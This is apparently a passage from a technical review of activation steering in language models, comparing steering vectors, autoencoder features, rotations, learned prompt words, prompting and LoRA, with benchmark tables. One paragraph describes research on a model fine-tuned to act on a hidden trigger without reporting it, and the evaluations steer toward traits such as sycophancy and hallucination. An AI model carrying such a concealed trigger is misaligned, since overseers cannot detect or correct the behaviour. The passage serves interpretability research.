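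A sparse autoencoder supplies vectors without any examples of a chosen concept. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active "features" out of tens of thousands. Each feature has a vector that a program can add to the residual stream. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted such features from Claude 3 Sonnet. In the demonstration that accompanied Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, turning up one of these features made the model's replies focus on the Golden Gate Bridge. Choosing the right feature is difficult. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features steer well if they have a clear effect on the output, but poorly if they only respond to relevant input. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised procedure to select features and got close to LoRA's performance on AxBench.

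### Layer, strength and position

Steering usually works best near the middle of the model. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B. This fits their finding that examples with and without a behaviour begin to separate about a third of the way through. For refusal, the separation appeared suddenly at layer 10. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of six behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in which the 15th of 28 layers worked best. The wedding vector had its largest effect much earlier, at layer 6 of the 48 in GPT-2-XL, so the best layer probably depends on the concept as well as the model.

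Late layers are harder to steer, probably because few layers remain to act on the change. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested autoencoder features in a model with nine billion parameters. At layer 20, 2.7% of the features needed a strength above the highest tested, compared with 46% at layer 36.

The effect of a given strength depends on the length of the activation. Suppose αv has length 5 and is perpendicular to h. If h has length 10, the sum points 27° away from h, but if h has length 100, it points only 3° away. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that activations in Qwen2.5-7B grow much longer from one layer to the next, so a strength that suits one layer may be far too weak at a later one. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that length also varies between inputs, especially in Gemma models. Xenos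 and colleagues deal with this by making the strength proportional to the length of each token's activation.

Published values of α are also hard to compare because Wu and colleagues rescale most of their vectors to length 1, while Turner and colleagues multiply the raw difference by α. Most operators try a range of strengths for each vector, since too little has no visible effect and too much ruins the text. Bao and colleagues point out that this can take hundreds of sample responses per vector.

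The operator must also choose which positions to change. Turner and colleagues changed the start of the prompt, and Panickssery and colleagues changed every position after the prompt. Many trained vectors apply to the whole prompt and answer. Bao and colleagues trained separate vectors for several of these choices. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B, with prompts averaging 17 tokens. Each figure is the best score from a search over training settings, on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2.

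| Positions changed | Concept | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| Full prompt | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| First two and last two | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| First four and last four | 1.09 | 0.89 |

Steering the full prompt brought out the concept most strongly but made the rest of the answer much worse. Steering only two tokens at each end of the prompt gave the best overall score, and it also scored best in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B.

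A steering vector added to only a few prompt tokens affects the answer only through attention, as a learned word does. Bao and colleagues found that the best direction for those tokens differs from the best direction for the whole sequence, so an operator can't simply reuse a vector made for the whole sequence.

### Adding compared with rotating

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation, as the two-entry example shows. Vu and Nguyen argue that only the direction should change. Current models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention and MLP block, so the block receives almost no information about the original length.

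Their alternative is to rotate the activation within a plane that contains the concept's direction. *Selective Steering* (2026) defines the plane by two perpendicular unit vectors, b₁ and b₂, so the part of h in the plane is (b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ)h. A rotation by θ moves a point (x, y) in the plane to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ) and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Vu and Nguyen show that, if the activation's length is held constant, addition is a restricted form of rotation that can never reach 180°.

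In the earlier example, adding 2v turned (1, 1) into (5, 1). Rotating (1, 1) to the same angle gives (1.39, 0.28). After rescaling, the next block receives the same input whether we add or rotate. But rotation shrinks the second entry from 1 to 0.28, so what later layers add to the stream can outweigh it more easily.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested both sides of this argument on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The probes did about as well when every activation had the same length, but were close to chance when given only the length, so the concepts were encoded almost entirely in the activations' direction.

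Keeping an activation's length constant still worked poorly for strong steering. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept's direction, making them 20% longer reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed the effect on the concept. They suggest that a strong concept at fixed length leaves too little room for other information, which matches the shrinking second entry in the example. They steered at only one layer, three quarters of the way through each model, so the best length may differ at other layers. Xenos and colleagues also found no general advantage for rotation. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored below plain difference in means in all four areas they tested.

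### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding one fixed vector to many activations makes sense only if the concept corresponds to roughly the same direction in all of them. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

The idea goes back to research on word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Such relationships don't always hold, even in word embeddings. Lee and colleagues note that one well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but fewer than 30% in a larger collection.

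The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Moving forward one day is then a rotation, so adding the same vector can't do it for every day. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that such a feature can still be linear in a broader sense, because it lies in a two-dimensional plane.

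The weak form is only that some features are directions. It has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that each claim should specify the model, the place in it, the feature and the data. The exact definition of the feature can make a large difference. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with 62–75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%. Frequency in the training data seems to matter too. The relation between countries and capitals is approximately linear in some models, but the relation between companies and chief executives, whose names appear together less often, is not.

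A successful probe shows that information is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Turner and colleagues consider steering stronger evidence of use, because adding a vector in a given direction changes the output. This does show that the later layers respond to the direction, at least on the inputs tested. It doesn't show that the response is proportional to α, or that the weights of a good probe would make a good steering vector.

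Yao and colleagues use a change of coordinates to explain how a probe differs from a steering vector. Suppose both are (1, 1), and the model is rewritten so that the first entry of every activation doubles, with the later weights adjusted to compensate. To work as before, the steering vector must become (2, 1), but the probe must become (0.5, 1). They now point in different directions, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. ReFT-r1 makes the two the same vector, which is convenient, but the hypothesis doesn't require it.

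The hypothesis also allows a model to represent more concepts than its activation vector has entries. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of linearly stored features can be exponential in the number of neurons. The directions for that many features can't all be perpendicular, so adding a vector for one concept will usually move the activation slightly along others.

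Mathematical proofs give some reason to expect training to produce linear structure, but Lee and colleagues stress that these proofs cover only the last layer, just before the unembedding. In experiments, directions are clearest and steering is most effective in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

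## When a steering vector can do the work of a word

Because a learned word occupies its own position, each later position can attend to it strongly or hardly at all. A steering vector changes existing positions, so any later position that attends to one of them also receives the change.

Adding a vector at the input layer has the same effect as replacing one word with another. Suppose embeddings had two entries, with (2, 1) for "good" and (0, 4) for "~short". If a program adds (−2, 3) to the embedding of "good", the layers above receive (0, 4) and compute exactly what they would if the user had typed "~short" instead of "good". Adding the same vector to every token in a prompt replaces each different word with a different new word, and the prompt stays the same length.

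### Injecting a word compared with adding an activation

Most steering happens at layers above the embedding, and Turner and colleagues tested whether activation addition there is still just an indirect way of inserting a word. One of their vectors was the activation for "Anger" minus the activation for "Calm" at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL, multiplied by 10. Because the residual stream is a running sum, this vector includes the difference between the two words' embeddings, which might have caused the whole effect. So they tried adding only the embedding difference at layer 20. The full vector made the model abusive, but the embedding difference had little or no effect. Using activations from layer 2 had an intermediate effect, with some samples insulting the reader and others calling the reader "a very nice person".

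The early layers clearly contribute something. However, early activations in GPT-2-XL have much smaller norms than those at layer 20, which may explain part of the weakness. The test also skips the layers that would normally process an inserted word. It therefore shows that an unprocessed embedding is not an effective steering vector at layer 20, but not whether a word at the input could produce one.

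Their other experiment is more convincing. They either steered with the "weddings" vector or put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence, and measured how well the model predicted the text. On sentences about weddings, the vector reduced perplexity by 12.5% and the word reduced it by 11%. On unrelated sentences, the vector changed perplexity by less than 1%, while the word raised it by 13%. The experiment tested only one word in one old model, and "weddings" is an odd way to begin an unrelated sentence.

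As Turner and colleagues also argue, a program can add three times "wedding" and subtract three times a blank space at a single position, but no sequence of ordinary vocabulary words can. A learned word's embedding, however, can be any vector, including that sum.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a related result: under their assumptions, a steered activation has probability zero of exactly matching one produced by any prompt, even when the vector is a difference in means. This is because a model with a fixed vocabulary has only countably many possible prompts, while its activation space is continuous. Someone could design a vector to match a particular prompt's activation, but the steered and prompted runs would almost surely diverge at the next token. In tests on three models, they found no prompt that matched the steered activations,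 and text built from the nearest tokens didn't reproduce the steered answers.

They conclude that no prompt can produce the same internal behaviour. This is right for exact activations, but two slightly different activations can easily lead to the same answer. The counting argument also relies on the fixed vocabulary, so it does not apply to a trainable embedding.

### One attention head, two queries

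A vector could still stand in for a word if later positions received the same information from both. Suppose an attention head can see two tokens, A and B. Each has a weight of 1 (before the head divides by the total) and a value of 0, so the head's output is 0. Now add a new word with a weight of 2 and a value of 1:

output = (1×0 + 1×0 + 2×1) ÷ (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5

Leaving out the word and shifting B's value to 1 gives the same result:

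output = (1×0 + 1×1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5

For this query, the shift has exactly the same effect as the word. Suppose a later position has a different query, which still gives A and B a weight of 1 each but gives the new word a weight of 0. (Real weights are exponentials, so they can get very close to zero but never reach it.) The output is then 0 with the word in the text, but still 0.5 with the shifted B. The later position can give the word no weight and still use B, but it can't remove the effect of the shift without giving B no weight either.

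Steering every visible position is even less selective. If the query stays the same, adding v to every position changes every match score by the same amount, so the softmax leaves the attention weights unchanged. Every value shifts by W_V v, where W_V is the matrix that computes values. Because the weights sum to 1, the output also shifts by W_V v, whatever the query is.

Steering also changes the query at each steered position. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that the new query redirects attention only if it changes the scores of different keys by different amounts. In a case study of refusal, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that steering worked largely through the values and hardly at all through the attention scores.

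### The condition for an exact match

Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable vector can reproduce the effect of an added word on one attention head. Let t be a token already in the text, with representation hₜ, and let p be the added one, with representation hₚ. A later position with state h computes the query q = W_Q h, which gives the two tokens weights aₜ and aₚ before normalisation. Adding a vector r to hₜ changes both the key and the value of t. The steered token can stand in for the pair if it has:

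- weight: aₜ + aₚ
- value: (aₜvₜ + aₚvₚ) ÷ (aₜ + aₚ)

In the example, B would need a weight of 3 and a value of ⅔, which again gives an output of (1×0 + 3×⅔)/(1 + 3) = 0.5. Shifting B's value to 1 met neither requirement but gave the same output for that query, so the two requirements are sufficient but not necessary.

The theorem has one condition. There must be a direction z that leaves the value unchanged (W_V z = 0) but changes the match score for this query (q · W_K z ≠ 0, where W_K computes keys). The vector is then:

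r = [aₚ ÷ (aₜ + aₚ)] (hₚ − hₜ) + cz

The first term gives the steered token the right value, and c adjusts its attention weight. The condition is mild because, if the residual stream has 4,096 entries and a head's values have 128, at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged, and only one of them has to affect the score.

This r is built for a single state h, but it also works for any other state h′ whose query differs from q only in directions perpendicular to both of these vectors:

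- W_K(hₚ − hₜ), which keeps the weights of p and t in the same ratio
- W_K r, which keeps the steered token's change in weight the same

With 128 entries in each key, the query can therefore move freely in 126 dimensions, or 127 if the two vectors lie on the same line. But the second query in the example differs in a way that changes the new word's weight relative to B's.

For other queries, Zhu and Zhu bound the error. If ρ is the query's distance from the matching set, and D is the largest distance between any two of the original values, then:

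error ≤ D (2‖kₚ − kₜ‖ + ‖W_K r‖) ρ ÷ (4√dₖ)

The error also can't exceed D. In an invented example with D = 1, ‖kₚ − kₜ‖ = 4, ‖W_K r‖ = 8 and dₖ = 64, the bound is 0.5ρ, so if a query is 0.2 away from the matching set, the output changes by at most 0.1.

A similar vector exists for a prompt of several tokens, and for steering that adds the same r at several positions. But the match holds when the query changes only if all these tokens keep their relative weights, and each additional key can rule out another direction in which the query can change. With 128-entry keys, a ten-token prompt and one steered token rule out up to 11 directions. Steering more positions also adds constraints, so it doesn't make the match more robust.

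### Tests on a real model, and what the theorem holds fixed

Zhu and Zhu checked this geometry in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, using 100 examples. The matching set lost dimensions as they added prompt tokens or steered tokens. They then fitted a vector that steered one input token and three generated tokens to imitate four prompt tokens. The error was very small at the original query and grew as they moved the query away from the matching set. Longer prompts and more steered positions generally made the match worse. The proofs leave out the normalisation and position information in the model's attention, so they did not guarantee these results.

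They also worked out how strongly to steer one position to replace weaker steering at several. If attention weights barely change, the strength at the single position should be:

β = λ × (total weight of all the steered positions) ÷ (weight of the single position)

Here λ is the strength used at each position when steering several positions. If the first of two positions receives a quarter of the attention and the second receives the rest, steering only the first takes a strength of 4λ. In OLMo, the predicted strength gave the lowest average error of the strengths tested.

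All these results assume that the states the head works with stay fixed. In a real run, an added word changes the attention output at the first layer, so every later layer receives different queries, keys and values. The model may soon write different text as well. Zhu and Zhu say they haven't shown that prompting and steering are equivalent across a full run of the model.

A vector that works for one head also doesn't necessarily work for the others in its layer. Zhu and Zhu construct a two-head case in which the added token is an exact copy of one already in the prompt. Each head has a shift that works for it, but no single shift works for both. Both heads have to output about −0.42, and a shared shift that keeps their outputs equal can't bring them below about −0.28. In another of their examples, the errors of two heads cancel when the layer combines them, so whether an exact match exists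 depends on the weights.

Zhu and Zhu also solved for a vector that would imitate a written safety instruction across all heads, and compared it with an ordinary difference-in-means vector for safety. The cosine similarity was positive at every layer they evaluated. They call the two vectors "highly correlated" in the main text but only partially aligned in the appendix, and the appendix description seems more accurate. Encouraged by this result, they tried steering only the first few positions of an answer, which often kept most of the change in behaviour.

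### Prompts as vectors that vary from token to token

*Steer Like the LLM* begins by measuring how a prompt changes a model's activations. The method is to generate an answer with an instruction in the prompt, run the model on the same answer without the instruction, and subtract one set of activations from the other, token by token. A prompt for sycophancy changed the activations strongly at some tokens of the answer and barely at others, whereas a fixed steering vector would change them in the same direction and by the same amount at every token.

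The paper therefore replaces the fixed strength with one that depends on the activation:

h′ = h + α max(0, w · h + b) z

Training sets the steering direction z as well as w and b, which determine how strongly to steer each token. One version directly minimises the difference between the steered activations and those produced by prompting.

The paper measures how closely a steering method imitates a prompt by dividing the method's error by the size of the prompt's effect, so a model with no steering scores 1. Single-layer methods scored above 1 at the layer where they acted, so their activations were further from the prompted ones than those of an unsteered model. They scored below 1 in later layers, so the rest of the network partly corrected the mismatch. A token-by-token intervention at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B produced activations that, from layer 10 onwards, were closer to the prompted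 ones than those produced by a differently worded prompt for the same trait.

The difference matters most for instructions about format. Gemma-2-9B followed 86% of them when they were in the prompt and 11% when they were missing. Without them in the prompt, a fixed vector at one layer raised the rate to 13%, and varying the strength by token raised it to 66%. A fixed vector at every layer reached 50%, so varying the strength is not the only way to improve. For several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the distance to the prompted activations, which suggests that the effect of these instructions doesn't lie along a single direction. Some instructions also contain details that one vector for the whole type can't convey, such as whether to write two sections or three.

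Zhu and Zhu cite a related method from *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which the intervention follows the contributions a prompt makes through attention.

### Prompting and steering as changes in one belief

A vector and a prompt can have the same effect on behaviour without producing the same activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat both as ways to change how probable a concept is according to the model. On their account, examples in the prompt provide evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior probability, before any evidence. In Bayesian reasoning, the logarithms of the odds add up:

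log odds = am + b + γNˢ

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b sets the starting odds. The exponent s is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before. The constants a and γ convert steering strength and examples into log odds.

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and s = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds, because √16 = 4 cancels b. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the model needs only 4 examples. Near even odds, a small change in the number of examples or the steering strength can cause a large change in behaviour.

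Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 example yes-or-no answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. It also predicted the number of examples needed to reach even odds, with a correlation of 0.97.

An S-shaped curve will fit many probabilities that rise from near 0 to near 1, so the evidence that the two effects add together is more informative than the fit of any one curve. That evidence comes from averages over many prompts, mostly for two-way choices, and only at moderate steering strengths. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Because the equation uses the number of worked examples, it can't be used to calculate how much steering would match a written instruction or a learned word.

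### When fine-tuning amounts to one added vector

If the term BAh that LoRA adds to the activations points in nearly the same direction for every input, fine-tuning has in effect learned a steering vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Gemma 3 12B, in cases where fine-tuning has surprisingly broad effects. For instance, a model trained only to pick the risky option in scenarios later describes itself as risk-taking.

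Wang and colleagues restricted LoRA to a single layer and recorded what it added at 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these additions lay along the same line. The researchers turned them into one fixed vector, and adding it to the original model reproduced some of the fine-tuned behaviour, though less reliably. Vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on every task except one involving a hidden trigger. These results are good evidence about LoRA at one layer but weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general, since LoRA on all layers barely generalised on two of the tasks.

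One of those tasks comes close to training a learned word. The training data gave distances and directions between real cities and a hidden city known by a codename such as "City 12345", and the model had to identify the hidden city. Wang and colleagues added the vector only where the codename appeared, so it changed the meaning of that one expression. The vector usually didn't resemble the average activation for the city's real name minus the average for the codename, and different training runs produced quite different vectors.

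In the hidden-trigger task, a constant vector had an effect that depended on the prompt. The model had to choose the risky option only if the prompt contained a certain trigger. Wang and colleagues always added the vector at the last token, yet the model chose correctly in almost all new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes the last token's query so that it attends to the trigger when there is one. Restoring the original queries at every layer removed the effect. The effect can depend on the prompt because the vector changes the token that attends to others, rather than the token being attended to, as in the example with A and B. Neither the vector nor LoRA taught the model to report that it had a trigger.

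*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) follows up this work and also uses a single vector to recover fine-tuned behaviour.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, gives similar results. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors this way and obtained much of the improvement in reasoning that full fine-tuning gives. Their last-layer vector acted almost like a word. It mainly affected the first token of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. The vector one layer earlier left attention patterns largely unchanged and acted through the MLP block and the unembedding.

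*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) also found that steering vectors nearly matched full fine-tuning on mathematics and sometimes beat it. Where they fell short, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in most cases, plausibly because what it adds can vary with the input.

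## How strongly each method brings out a concept

A prompt, a steering vector and a small change to the weights can sometimes have the same effect, but they may not work equally well on a typical concept. AxBench is the most systematic comparison of prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors. It doesn't include learned words, so the evidence on those comes from smaller studies with other models and judges.

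### Prompts, fine-tuning and vectors on AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, steering at two layers of each. Every layer had its own list of 500 concepts. Each concept came with 72 answers that contained it, and all the concepts on a list shared the same 72 ordinary answers as negative examples. The steering methods could use all 144 examples, while the fine-tuning methods used only the 72 with the concept. Prompting used no examples; another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's instruction.

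Each method was then tested on adding the concept to answers to ten everyday instructions. The table shows average overall scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
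| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Vector trained at strength 1 | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

LoReFT learns a low-rank change to the activations instead of the weights, and Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning. Because full fine-tuning is costly, they ran it only on the smaller model and for only 20 concepts per list.

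On the smaller model, prompting, LoReFT and full fine-tuning score similarly, and ReFT-r1 at layer 10 scores almost the same as LoRA. On the larger model, prompting scores far above the other methods. Its score rises by almost half, while LoReFT's rises slightly and LoRA's falls slightly. This is probably because a larger model follows written instructions better, while the 72 training answers contain no more information.

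Difference in means beat the autoencoder features on average, but it did better on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. Prompting beat the features on 94.5%.

Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models specifically to follow instructions. This matters if the aim is to learn how well a model's internal directions capture concepts, but someone who just wants the concept in the output has no reason to discount the advantage that training gives prompting.

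### Detecting a concept is not the same as producing it

Wu and colleagues also used most of these methods to detect concepts. To detect a concept with a steering vector, they took the dot product of each activation with the vector and treated a high result as a sign that the concept was present. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. To make the test harder, they included some texts without the concept that used a related word in a different sense.

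| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained at strength 1 | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The three best detectors are statistically indistinguishable at detection, yet their steering scores range from 0.098 to 0.543. A linear probe can separate the texts by any difference between them, including differences that the later layers ignore.

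The two autoencoder rows show most clearly that detection can improve without steering improving, since both use the same set of features and the same steering method. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples, rather than the one whose label matched, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering very slightly worse.

A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, detected the concepts well, scoring 0.914. Many of the concepts are tied to particular vocabulary, so a direction that responds to a few characteristic words can detect them well but be of little use for getting the model to write about them.

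ReFT-r1 shows that one vector can do both jobs reasonably well, but Wu and colleagues trained it for both.

### The case for autoencoders, revisited

A feature can't bring out its labelled concept if the label is wrong, so AxBench's autoencoder scores depend partly on how accurate the labels are. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels and got much better results.

One study ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, it recorded how often each feature was active, then looked for features active mainly in posts with a particular tag. It ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. It then steered with each feature at a range of strengths.

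On several forums, the average score was about the same as LoRA's on AxBench (roughly 0.6), but prompting still did better. Some of the successes are rather clumsy. With the "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French as "Bonsoir", then warned the user to drink responsibly. The response scored 1 for fluency and 2 each for concept and instruct, for an overall score of 1.5.

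The improvement over AxBench's autoencoder scores is probably real. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their original labels, and these scored about as poorly as in AxBench, so the gain doesn't come from another change in the set-up.

The comparison with LoRA is much weaker, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench and LoRA wasn't trained on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's labels, which suggests that tags like "alcohol" and "dinosaur" are easier concepts than the ones in AxBench, so LoRA might well have scored higher on them too. The same procedure failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

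The result seems to conflict with AxBench's finding about detection, since Jørgensen and Hansen chose features mostly by how well they detected a tag. Leaving out the check on the features' effect on the output made only a modest difference. But AxBench starts with a concept and uses the best feature it can find, even if the match is poor, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the pairs that matched best and discard the rest. Their approach is a reasonable way to show that some features steer well, but it doesn't help someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept.

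Better feature selection has had mixed results on AxBench's own concepts. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Bao and colleagues list a score of 0.546 from earlier work that kept only features with a clear effect on the output, compared with 0.191 in the original benchmark. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge which features were likely to steer well, based on descriptions of what activates each feature and how it affects the output. Averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs, this selection scored about 0.17, which is 23% higher than the unfiltered features' 0.140 but well below ReFT-r1's 0.509 at the same layer. Such filters also leave out some concepts, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of methods that must attempt all 500.

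### Trained interventions that beat the prompt

The 2025 ranking, which put prompting ahead of every steering method, no longer holds in general. Part of the gap came from how Wu and colleagues trained the vectors. Bao and colleagues kept the same likelihood loss but trained the steering strength together with the direction, which raised the score at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B from 0.072 to 0.736. The table compares prompting with newer methods. The last two rows are from *Steer Like the LLM*, whose method varies the strength from token to token.

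| Method | Gemma 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 9B, layer 20 | Qwen 32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| One vector, likelihood loss | 0.736 | – | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| One vector, preference loss | 0.769 | – | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens, preference loss | 0.803 | – | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Varying strength, one layer | – | 0.618 | 0.900 | – |
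| Varying strength, every layer | – | 0.871 | 1.120 | – |

A single vector added to only four tokens of the prompt scores higher than prompting on the smallest and largest models, but not on Gemma-2-9B. The Qwen figures cover 100 concepts rather than 500, and a lead of 0.04 there is weak evidence of a real difference.

On Gemma-2-9B, the only method in the table that matches prompting acts at every layer rather than just one. The training target seems to matter as much as the number of layers. A fixed vector at every layer scored 0.757 on this model when trained with the likelihood loss, but 1.053 when *Steer Like the LLM* trained it to reproduce the activations that a prompt produces.

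The best method outscores prompting because its answers get higher concept ratings. On Gemma-2-2B, part of that gain came with answers that were noticeably less relevant to the user's instruction.

The same study dealt with this problem more directly in a second comparison. It adjusted each method's strength until the answers were as coherent as those produced by prompting, then measured how strongly they showed three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The scores are averages over the three traits, and a higher score means a stronger trait.

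| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Difference in means, which takes the least compute, does worst here by a large margin. The choice between one layer and every layer affects the results much more than the choice between fixed and varying strength. On the two Llama models, the best intervention at every layer scores only slightly higher than the prompt, and the test used just 20 questions per trait, with ten answers to each. The lead over the prompt is more convincing on Qwen.

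These methods learn from prompted answers, so training them still requires a prompt or another source of good examples. They can outperform the prompt because researchers can remove its failed answers from the training data. For the trait tests, *Steer Like the LLM* removed answers that were incoherent or didn't show the trait.

### A learned word in place of a description

Hewitt and colleagues tried learned words on five AxBench concepts, picked at random from those about ordinary text. They used the newer Gemma-3-4B-IT, with 670 instructions for training and 100 others for testing. AxBench has a standard prompt for getting a model to include a described concept, such as "references to islands and geographical locations", in its answer to an instruction. The researchers gave Gemma this prompt, sampled three answers per instruction and used them as the chosen responses. They then replaced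 the description in the prompt with a new word and trained its embedding.

| Concept | Concept rating with the word | Instruct rating with the word | Overall, word | Overall, full prompt | Overall, no concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands and places | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.92 | 0.40 |
| Forms of "write" | 1.87 | 1.93 | 1.78 | 1.76 | 0.00 |
| Payments and salaries | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 0.12 |
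| Streams and streaming | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.89 | 0.01 |
| Images and their data types | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.82 | 1.81 | 0.00 |

On average, the learned words score 1.79, the full prompt scores 1.82, and a prompt that doesn't mention the concept scores 0.11. The words therefore close 98% of the gap between not mentioning the concept and using the full prompt. Only the word for payments falls clearly short. It brought payments into every answer but made some answers stray from the question.

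The test is easier than it looks because the same model wrote the training answers when given the full prompt. Gemma could already write about islands when asked, so training only had to find one embedding that triggers the same behaviour as a short English phrase. The instruction to include a concept also stayed in the prompt, so the word didn't have to convey it. The experiment therefore mainly shows that one embedding can hold the content of a brief description with little loss, and it gives no reason to prefer the word to the description.

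The learned words' high scores don't show that they bring out concepts more strongly than steering vectors do. Prompting also scored higher in Hewitt and colleagues' test, at 1.82, than in the original benchmark, where it scored at most 1.07. Hewitt and colleagues used a different model, a different judge and far fewer concepts, any of which could explain the difference.

### A word, a prompt and LoRA on Mistral 7B

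In December 2025, Park and colleagues directly compared learned words with LoRA fine-tuning. They trained one word, "~short", for short answers and another, "~kidmode", for answers that a schoolchild could follow. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers to 1,030 questions, and the researchers tested each method on 300 more. They trained LoRA on the same answers with the same loss and settings, but left out the request for a "~short" or "~kidmode" answer, so LoRA had to make the behaviour the model's new default. LoRA had 3.4 million trainable numbers, while each word had 4,096.

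For comparison, they also gave the unmodified model the written instructions that had produced the training answers. GPT-4o-mini rated child-friendliness from 1 to 10.

| Method | Average words | Gap closure | Child-friendliness | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | 303.1 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Training answers | 41.2 | 100% | 7.5 | 100% |
| Written instruction | 54.7 | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
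| Learned word | 53.0 | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| LoRA | 346.3 | −16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |
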